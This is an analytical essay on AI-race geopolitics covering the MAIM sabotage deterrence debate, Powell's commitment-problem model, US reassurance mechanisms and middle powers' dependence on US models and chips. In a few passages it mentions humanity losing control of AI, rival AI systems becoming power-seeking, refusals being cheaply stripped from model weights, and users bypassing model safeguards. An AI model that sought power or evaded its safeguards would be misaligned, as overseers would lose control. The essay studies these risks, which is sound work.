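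In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) thinks it would be more feasible to deter particular uses of military AI than its development. Her reasons are that a state cannot clearly forbid a capability it cannot describe, and that a rival that develops the capability may take years to put it to military use. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried instead that a recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

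In reply to Abecassis, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail to make a limit clear, minor sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

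The answer on speed is reasonable but rests on forecasts. The power grid is a weaker example. Rivals may never have wanted to cause a blackout, so the absence of one doesn't show that the vague threat deterred them, just as the absence of a Soviet invasion of NATO doesn't prove that the American guarantee worked. AI's takeover of research is also harder to recognize than a blackout because it can happen one task at a time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that the early stages of a feedback loop may already be visible in the crucial role of AI coding agents. Delaney warns that a leading country could exploit this gradual change by adding computing power and automation in steps too small to provoke anyone.

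Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM still has to work under the actual conditions of the race. If rivals cannot see each other's progress, threats tied to that progress will be unreliable, whatever the cause of the secrecy.

### Could they stop it?

Sabotage is easiest while AI depends on a few huge data centers full of scarce chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect this to change because companies may spread training across many sites, guard those sites better, and use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage, even in wars between states that are good at them. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, governments would have only missiles left to stop a rival's training.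 One might then fire a missile at a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting AI projects would take so much time and effort that a country would fall behind, and that doing so anyway, despite repeated warnings, would show rivals its hostile intentions. The first argument holds for now, but the second fails because companies also have to protect their models from criminals and terrorists, and outsiders cannot tell whether security measures are meant to stop thieves or saboteurs. According to Delaney, people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see inside AI projects. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns about powerful AI reaching rogue actors, who would benefit from the same security gaps.

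Even successful sabotage would only delay superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that chips and algorithms would keep improving, so developers would eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without giant data centers. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years, and those would be much easier to hide.

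Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and hope it will hold for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. That answers the objection if one round of threats is enough. If states had to keep carrying out the threat, the risk of war would add up. If each act of sabotage carried a 3 percent chance of war and gained six months, a five-year delay would take ten acts and carry a total risk of about 26 percent.

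### Would anyone hold back?

Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that MAIM might not deter a state even if everyone believed the threat. A state that halts its program loses about as much as it would if the program were sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Abecassis made a similar objection.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less alarming methods than recursion, and its response would show others how determined it was. These benefits are real, but they come from slowing a rival and learning about its resolve, whereas the original claim was that the rival would hold back. They do think that in practice no state would race at all costs when faced with such threats. The numerical example suggests that this depends on the sabotage working nearly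 every time or doing a lot of additional harm, which would also make war more likely.

Wildeford and Delaney objected that states would often be unable to tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this does not matter, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who carries it out. But they also want early sabotage to send a message. That message won't get through if a company blames a failed training run on a software bug, and it becomes dangerous if the company suspects the wrong country.

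Hendrycks and Khoja reject the complaint that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. Whoever is right, the threat would not be purely deterrent. If companies are already working toward recursion, telling them to stop is closer to compellence, which strategists consider harder than deterrence. Lonergan adds that the people to be persuaded may be company executives, whose interests can differ from their government's. Hendrycks and Khoja do not really answer this point. Delaney expects a government to take more control once its companies are attacked. This is plausible, but the control would come late, since the threat is meant to make an attack unnecessary.

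Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That comparison became less reassuring when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the United States and China.

Delaney starts with the 70 percent chance that China will expect to be disempowered. He gives a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then give way instead of risking a world war. He multiplies the three to get about 25 percent, which he presents as the chance that this process slows AI by six months or more. But the delay has already happened by the second step, and the chance of reaching that point is 42 percent. The estimate also includes only cases in which China attacks. If Washington held back because it expected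 an attack, deterrence would have worked, but the case would be counted as a failure.

Other strategists would rather make sabotage pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, drawing on measures that stabilized the Cold War. This is nearly the opposite of keeping data centers vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience would make an attack less tempting, but a rival that expected to lose everything might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance, so the assurances would have to be convincing.

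### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues described three risks of racing to superintelligence: a rival may win, fear of being overtaken may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. A successful threat of sabotage would reduce the danger of losing the race or losing control, but it could make war more likely.

They doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop seemingly harmless research, especially since many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might take that risk rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States risked war in the Cuban missile crisis, particularly if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. The Cuban comparison only partly supports this view, because a president worried about an intelligence explosion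 might have neither evidence as clear as Kennedy's photographs nor an option like his blockade.

Skeptical leaders are thus less likely to start a war but also harder to deter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that states "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". Each side must think the other considers advanced AI either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance. A campaign to spread that belief might produce restraint, but it might also convince governments they must develop advanced AI first.

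Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this choice with a table of payoffs. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and being left behind 0. Each side then races whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. After allowing for catastrophic risks and doubts about dominance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower racing alone to 3 and a mutual race to 1. A state now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but still does better to race if the rival races. The argument therefore depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

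According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not appear to be racing yet, judging by its public statements and behavior. American policy is inconsistent, since Washington talks of winning the race but has loosened some controls on chip sales to China. If they are right, a threat of sabotage could either discourage a future race or help to start one. Secret preparations for sabotage would also make a crisis more dangerous, because a country that didn't know a rival had already broken into its systems might overestimate its chances in a war.

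The effect on loss of control is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think delay would give researchers more time to learn how to make AI act as its developers intend. But states that could not race might train their AI systems to police and undermine each other, which could make those systems more likely to seek power. Rendall and colleagues prefer that countries share safety research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so sharing would help even if neither side trusted the other to slow down.

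### Could a state threaten sabotage for an ally?

One extension of MAIM would give less powerful states a role in enforcement. An international organization would keep most of the computing power for frontier AI at a few closely monitored sites. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could together shut down the computers remotely if they thought a project was dangerous. As a last resort, states with the necessary weapons could also attack a site on their own, for example if one country had captured the organization.

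Under the same proposal, France, Britain and the European Union would begin the process, partly by announcing that they might intervene against dangerous AI projects outside a common framework, including those of an ally. France could therefore end up threatening American data centers while allied with the United States. The author admits being unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

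Letting more states act also creates more chances for error. If each of ten members had a 2 percent chance a year of attacking a site by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 18 percent a year. Requiring three of the ten to agree would greatly reduce the danger of a mistaken shutdown, unless they all relied on the same faulty intelligence. It would not prevent mistakes by states that kept the right to act alone.

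The proposal does not cover how a patron could use its own threats to protect a particular ally, so this paragraph draws inferences from research on alliances. If China were close to building a superintelligence that could dominate every other country, the United States would have its own reasons to sabotage the project, and Japan would hardly need a treaty to believe that it would. A less powerful system that endangered Japan but not the United States would again raise de Gaulle's question of whether the United States would put itself at risk for an ally, because sabotage could lead to attacks on American data centers. Japan might also fear that the United States would act too soon, since China could retaliate against targets in Japan first.

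Protecting an ally's data centers would be harder still. Rehman points out that the United States has not said whether its own AI companies or computing infrastructure would fall under its nuclear umbrella in wartime. An enemy that is unsure whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend a data center in Virginia will doubt even more that it would do so for one in Norway. A missile strike on Norway would clearly be an attack on an ally, but it might not be clear that malicious code or a cut cable was one, and the United States would have to know who was responsible before it could punish them.

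The attacker's motives would also matter. In the simple model of a guarantee, a 10 percent chance of a response was enough to deter a challenger that stood to gain 10 from an attack and lose 90 in a war. A state that believed a data center threatened its survival might value destroying it at 90. With the same 90 to lose in a war, it would be deterred only if it thought the chance of a response was at least 50 percent.

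Such a guarantee would also undermine MAIM, which depends on data centers staying vulnerable. If an American company moved its most advanced project to a protected ally, China could see the guarantee as protecting a bid for dominance. The ally would gain investment and perhaps a firmer American commitment, but it would also become a target. It would at least have more control over the project than a country hosting American nuclear warheads has over the warheads, because it could cut off the electricity.

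## Could the country that leads in AI reassure its rivals?

MAIM relies on threats because, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. But a country close to superintelligence could try to earn some of that trust. If its rivals believed it would not use its lead to destroy them, they would have less reason to launch a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a state from becoming stronger later.

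### Why rivals doubt a promise of future restraint

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell explained how a preventive war can start even when both sides know each other's strength and would be better off at peace. Suppose two states share something worth 1 every year. The winner of a war would keep all of it for good, but the war would destroy a share d of its value. Let x be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year, so that receiving 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − x) in total. One state is in decline, so its chance of winning a war falls from p₁ this year to p₂ next year and stays there.

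Attacking now is worth p₁(1 − d)/(1 − x) on average. If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is everything, worth 1. From next year on, the rising state will concede only as much as the declining state could expect from fighting then. The declining state therefore attacks if

p₁(1 − d)/(1 − x) > 1 + x·p₂(1 − d)/(1 − x).

If p₁ is 0.5, d is 0.2 and x is 0.9, attacking is worth 4.0 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.1, waiting is worth only 1.72, so it attacks. If the chance will fall only to 0.45, waiting is worth 4.24, so it waits. The state attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.42.

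War destroys a fifth of what the two states could have shared, so both would gain if the rising state could credibly promise to keep sharing fairly. But both sides already know that the rising state would have no reason to keep that promise next year, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

A more destructive war makes an attack less likely. If war destroyed more than 80 percent of the value, attacking would be worth less than 1, and the declining state would wait even if it expected to lose everything next year. A nuclear war could easily be that destructive. However, the model optimistically assumes that the rising state can hand over everything this year. If it could give up only half, waiting in the second case would be worth 3.74, and the declining state would attack instead.

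### When would fear of a rival's AI lead to an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack. They found that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a monopoly. RAND published the final version, with the same conclusion, as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

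Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in RAND's analysis: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Powell's inequality has rough counterparts to the first three but not the fourth, because the rising state in his model always uses its new strength. A country that wants to keep its lead and still reassure its rivals has to work mainly on convincing their leaders that conflict is not inevitable.

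According to Clark, RAND considers an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that falls behind has time to catch up.

Other experts doubt the shift would be so large. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defense possible, partly because nobody could test either under real conditions. A nuclear-armed government that accepted this argument would expect a much smaller fall in p₂.

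RAND's finding about monopolies implies that reassurance is harder. The only country with AGI starts out strong but will lose its advantage as others catch up, so it is the declining state in Powell's model. Its rivals may fear that it will use its lead to dominate them and that it will attack to stop them from catching up, so it would have to make a believable promise not to do either.

### Would faster progress be safer?

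In her chapter of the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. She says states in this period cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what those rivals intend, so they assume the worst. She compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps therefore prefers fast development, provided that other governments can follow it through published test results and estimates of computing power. She also hopes AGI could make crises safer by simulating how each side would interpret a move. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that speed is itself dangerous. He says companies already cut corners, and that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to delay releasing models for months.

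A different objection follows from Powell's model, in which war can start without any uncertainty. If governments overestimate each other's progress, more openness should calm them, as Kreps expects. But if one country is about to pull far ahead, openness would remove the doubt that had kept its rivals from attacking. Faster progress would also make the shift in power more abrupt.

### Greater power and changing intentions

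In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its adversaries. They call threatening another country's survival "trampling", and define restraint as a strategy of not doing so even if American AI made it easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a strong rival would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

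The first difficulty is the "power shift problem". American behavior today is weak evidence of what the United States would do if no other country could resist it. Penalties that seem large now might also become trivial if AI made the country vastly richer.

The type shift problem is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the rival, V what being trampled would cost it, and p the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if

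p ≤ c/V.

If a rival rates the harm from war at 20 and the harm from being trampled at 100, it would tolerate up to a 20 percent risk of being trampled before attacking, assuming that a preventive attack always works. If an attack worked only half the time, the rival would tolerate a 40 percent risk. This is one reason to disperse and harden data centers, as RAND recommends.

### Which signals can show restraint?

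Patell and Guest apply Quek's four kinds of costly signal to the problem of reassuring rivals. A patron uses these signals to show that it will fight, but here a state has to use them to show that it will hold back.

| Signal | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
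| **Sunk costs** | Paying now for research on AI that follows published rules | An aggressive government would pay too |
| **Installment costs** | Funding that research every year | An aggressive government would keep paying until it was ready |
| **Reducible costs** | Assets held abroad, which the country forfeits if it attacks | The assets must be worth more than dominance |

Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war, and dominance would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. To avoid the war, a restrained government would give up as much as 20 units, and an aggressive one as much as 120, because it would also gain dominance. The aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so accepting it wouldn't show rivals which kind of government they face. Sunk costs are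 usually more informative when a state makes a threat, because a determined state will accept a larger one than a bluffer will.

Tied hands and reducible costs can work, but mostly by making aggression unprofitable rather than by revealing who is aggressive. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least 100. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and other states might no longer be able to impose a penalty.

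They add that even a signal of this kind could fail if the government's intentions changed. In their model, though, a penalty big enough to stop an aggressive government would also stop a restrained government that later became equally aggressive. The signal would fail only if the later government wanted dominance so much that the penalty no longer deterred it.

### Making aggression impossible

A country could also try to remove its own option of aggression, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers could build AI that lacks the most threatening capabilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or AI that refuses to use those capabilities even when its operators ask. Rivals would be completely reassured if they were sure the guarantee would hold.

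Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can often remove its refusals cheaply. Rivals would also have to believe that the leading country had no secret system without these safeguards. Even a system that refused as intended might help with ordinary research that others could turn into weapons.

The guarantee would also have to survive when AI systems help build their successors, so each system would have to refuse to build one that lacked it. Patell and Guest warn that this could make a mistake permanent, because developers often need to change an AI's goals to make it safe. The same technique could lock in malicious principles as easily as respect for sovereignty.

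### What could the United States do now?

No measure available today would be enough on its own, so Patell and Guest propose combining several. Diplomacy is the simplest. Private assurances are easy to give and prove little, but regular talks could show whether rivals believe American commitments and give them new evidence of American intentions after a change of government.

Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The government could make those rules hard to remove, and could record any exceptions. Controls built into AI chips might limit dangerous capabilities more firmly, but they could take several years to develop.

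Other proposals concern who controls military force. The president could appoint people with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could declare that it would use secret AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. The Pentagon could also stop using the "waived" status, which limits what Congress learns about its most secret programs.

Congress could require consultation before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A 2014 bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, so similar wording could miss an attack by AI-enabled weapons that involved no soldiers and ended within hours. Covert action could also escape consultation, because a president can sometimes keep most members of the intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely.

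A pledge would probably also need an exception for defending allies. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as defending another country, and that it could use the same argument to justify an AI-enabled attack.

### More speculative mechanisms

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would place assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in another jurisdiction, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. The assets would then not have to be returned on a fixed date, after which an aggressive government could act freely. It would still be hard to agree on how many chips were enough, and a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might be able to take the chips back.

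"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and both sides would have reason to propose firing conditions that they secretly knew how to fake. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered forbidden territory, since it is easier for a weapon to detect where it is than to detect who started a war.

A third mechanism would automatically disable important American assets if the United States struck first, for example by cutting power to military data centers. Similarly, under the nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm could disable American defenses, and an enemy would have reason to cause one. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints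 today.

### Certainty and realistic uncertainty

Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult, though perhaps feasible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs, if rivals are confident that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to trample them. They think restraint is much more promising if rivals are, realistically, uncertain whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether it would abuse it.

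The earlier example shows why. A rival that tolerates a 20 percent risk and is certain of American dominance will refrain from attacking only if it believes the chance of aggression is no higher than 20 percent. But the rival might instead see a 50 percent chance that decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it. Even if the rival were sure of American aggression, the total risk would then be only 25 percent. Lowering the expected chance of aggression to 75 percent would cut the total to just under 19 percent, enough to prevent an attack.

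This is a good argument for modest measures, but they may stop being enough. If AI progress convinces rivals that the United States will become dominant, they will need much stronger reassurance, and by then it may be too late to build it.

### What could Anthropic's slowdown signal?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down so that their efforts to prevent risks could keep up.

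Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the other measures. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It is also delaying the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

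The stated aim was safety rather than reassuring China. The claims that follow about foreign governments are inferred from signaling theory and are not based on evidence of how any of them reacted.

In Quek's terms, the training delay is mainly a sunk cost and the recurring 14-day wait is an installment cost. A country planning to dominate others might accept both. A law would tie companies' hands more firmly, but it would cover only how they develop models, not what the American government does with them.

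Outsiders also cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company itself decides when it is ready to resume. Anthropic did disclose a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A foreign government therefore has some reason to believe the delay is real, but little reason to see it as a promise of restraint.

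Amodei's explanation may weaken the signal further. According to WPXI, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that American companies can slow down only within their lead over China and that democracies should keep this lead as large as possible. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the slowdown will last only as long as China stays behind. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

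The announcement could also cause alarm. Amodei wants the waiting period because AI may soon be able to build its own successor, the development that MAIM is meant to prevent. Tighter security would also make it harder for Chinese intelligence to learn what Anthropic was doing. Patell and Guest see a similar risk in new rules for AI-derived weapons, because the rules could suggest that such weapons are close.

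Foreign governments may treat a company's capabilities as those of its country. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers viewed Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power. Foreign governments have less reason to treat a company's restraint as its country's, because a company such as Anthropic can delay its own model but cannot make promises about how a future president will use it.

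The delay is better evidence that a leading American developer will give up some speed for safety. That might reassure a government worried about losing control of AI, but it should do much less to reassure one that fears American dominance.

### Would restraint last, and could others exploit it?

A promise may not outlast the government that makes it. If the chance that the leading country turns aggressive is 5 percent a year, the total risk is about 19 percent after four years and 40 percent after ten. A rival willing to accept a 20 percent risk could rely on the promise for four years but not for ten. Patell and Guest reply that restraint may need to last only until other countries catch up. Their reply is strong if leads stay short. But if AI starts improving itself, the leader may pull further ahead, and the promise would have to last much longer.

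Fears about hidden capabilities are harder to ease. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the United States has a secret project, and inspections would find such a project 70 percent of the time. If inspectors find nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to about 7 percent. That may be reassuring enough, but the inspectors would have to track much of the country's computing power, and the United States would fear that they were stealing its secrets.

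The fear that others will exploit restraint applies more to slowing down than to promising not to attack, because a promise alone does not reduce a country's lead. In an essay carried by WPXI, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the whole American industry lost six weeks and China did not slow down, it would lose about 12 to 23 percent of a lead that size.

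The loss could be smaller because Chinese developers learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. It also estimates that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases would shrink the lead less, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

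Stronger commitments create other risks. An enemy might trick an active shield into staying locked during a real attack. Once the United States had shown it could bind itself, rivals might also demand promises that went far beyond respecting their sovereignty. Patell and Guest want researchers to concentrate on mechanisms suited to reasonable demands, but chips held abroad could serve as collateral for almost any promise.

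## Are countries without frontier AI in the position of protected allies?

An American lead in AI would also affect countries that are not America's rivals. Few American allies can build frontier models, so their companies, hospitals and armed forces will probably run on American or Chinese ones. Such a country accepts dependence on a stronger state's AI and gives up some freedom of action in return for access to the best systems and some protection from enemies who use AI against it. Morrow thought weak allies trade autonomy for security in much the same way.

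Writers on AI usually call these countries middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the label is contested because some scholars define a middle power by its military strength, and others by its regional influence, its conduct in international bodies or how it describes itself.

### How much of alliance theory carries over?

Some writers use the language of alliances. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees a "Gaullist moment" of national ambition in many middle powers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says there is a case for seeking "protection" through close access to American or Chinese technology. A Chatham House research paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), calls states that align with a superpower "junior partners". An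 Italian news report, Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, warns that cooperation with Washington could expose Europe to the effects of a rivalry it does not control. The table distinguishes the parallels these writers draw from those inferred from alliance research.

| Alliance concept | Counterpart in AI | Origin of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **Patron and protégé** | The United States or China, and a country that relies on its AI | Chatham House, in slightly different words |
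| **Protection** | Models that find and fix software flaws before attackers use them | Chatham House |
| **Abandonment** | Losing access to models, chips or cloud services | Chatham House describes the risk, but the term is inferred |
| **Entrapment** | Having to join restrictions on China and suffer its retaliation | Key4biz describes a similar risk, but the term is inferred |
| **Burden-sharing** | Supplying money, electricity, minerals or chip-making equipment | Inferred |

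The comparison with protected allies is weakest on burden-sharing. In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, the small ally gets defense for free, but a middle power can't easily get AI for free, because a supplier can cut off one customer and keep serving the rest.

The patron's incentives also differ. Keeping a guarantee may mean fighting a war, while selling access to AI earns money, so the supplier ordinarily has little reason to stop. It is more likely to stop when it thinks sharing a model has become dangerous, which may be when its allies need the model most.

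### Losing access in June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could repair their systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also received access, and the European Union was offered it after talks. Chatham House reports that most other governments and central banks had no comparable access.

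Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. A smaller group got Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on June 12 the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguards.

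According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the government let about 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again in late June to defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

The order made no exception for allies, so a British hospital was in the same legal position as a Russian ministry. American organizations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. But the order had nothing to do with a quarrel between allies, so it was not a case of a patron punishing its allies. It also lasted less than three weeks and left older models available.

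Because Anthropic had to cut off its American customers too, the government had a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. If AI companies learn to check customers' nationality reliably, a later order could exempt Americans. That order would be easier for Washington to impose and could last much longer.

### Chips and the conditions attached to them

Washington can also set conditions on computing power. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The threshold is roughly equal to the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

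The rule also covers chips that a foreign company has already bought and installed. If the owner later rents them to a restricted customer above the threshold, it needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power.

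The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department thinks chips are likely to be diverted to prohibited users. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, so an American company can equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can. Officials reviewing applications will consider how well a country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with Washington, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

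The concern about diversion has some basis. In the Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. But the rule also gives Washington a say in whom other countries' companies may serve, much as a patron in Morrow's theory gains influence over its ally's policies.

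#### What Pax Silica offers

Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). On November 15, Singapore and eight other partners joined the United States in declaring that protecting sensitive technology is "a shared endeavor" (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The next day, the Commerce Department published the rule naming Singapore as a diversion risk.

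The United Arab Emirates signed the same declaration and got better treatment. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that most shipments of advanced chips there also need a license, but that officials presume they will approve it. Belonging to the partnership evidently does not determine how easily a country gets chips. Washington's confidence that the chips will stay where they are sent probably matters more, and what the country has to offer may too.

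Pax Silica members have no right to chips or models. Key4biz notes that the November declaration is not binding, provides no money and guarantees Europe no share of chip production, data centers or AI models. Members still expect benefits. An Emirati minister said in The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026) that the UAE would get faster approval for investments in the United States, and technology that many others lack, though "in a very structured way".

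Washington may also want its partners to stay out of competing initiatives. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters, which says Pax Silica members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization that Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover joint projects among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is evidence of what some officials want, not of American policy.

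### What can a middle power do?

Chatham House sets out four strategies: align with one superpower, specialize in part of the supply chain, share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining several suppliers with some national capacity.

**Alignment** is the quickest option. The UAE used its money, energy and location to obtain access to advanced models and a large American-backed data center project, and Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Few countries have as much to offer. An aligned country also has few other options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may lose access to the rival's technology. The June order showed that even close alignment does not guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis.

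**Specialization** gives the superpower a reason to keep its partner satisfied. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker. But a country can lose such an advantage. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

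Advocates disagree about how to use this kind of leverage. Forethought, a research organization, proposes that middle powers help the United States compete with China and in return insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, Forethought says, they should be willing to turn to China. Japan would struggle to make that threat credible because it relies on American troops for protection against China, though Brazil might be able to. Brookings argues against using supply chains for pressure at all, since that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

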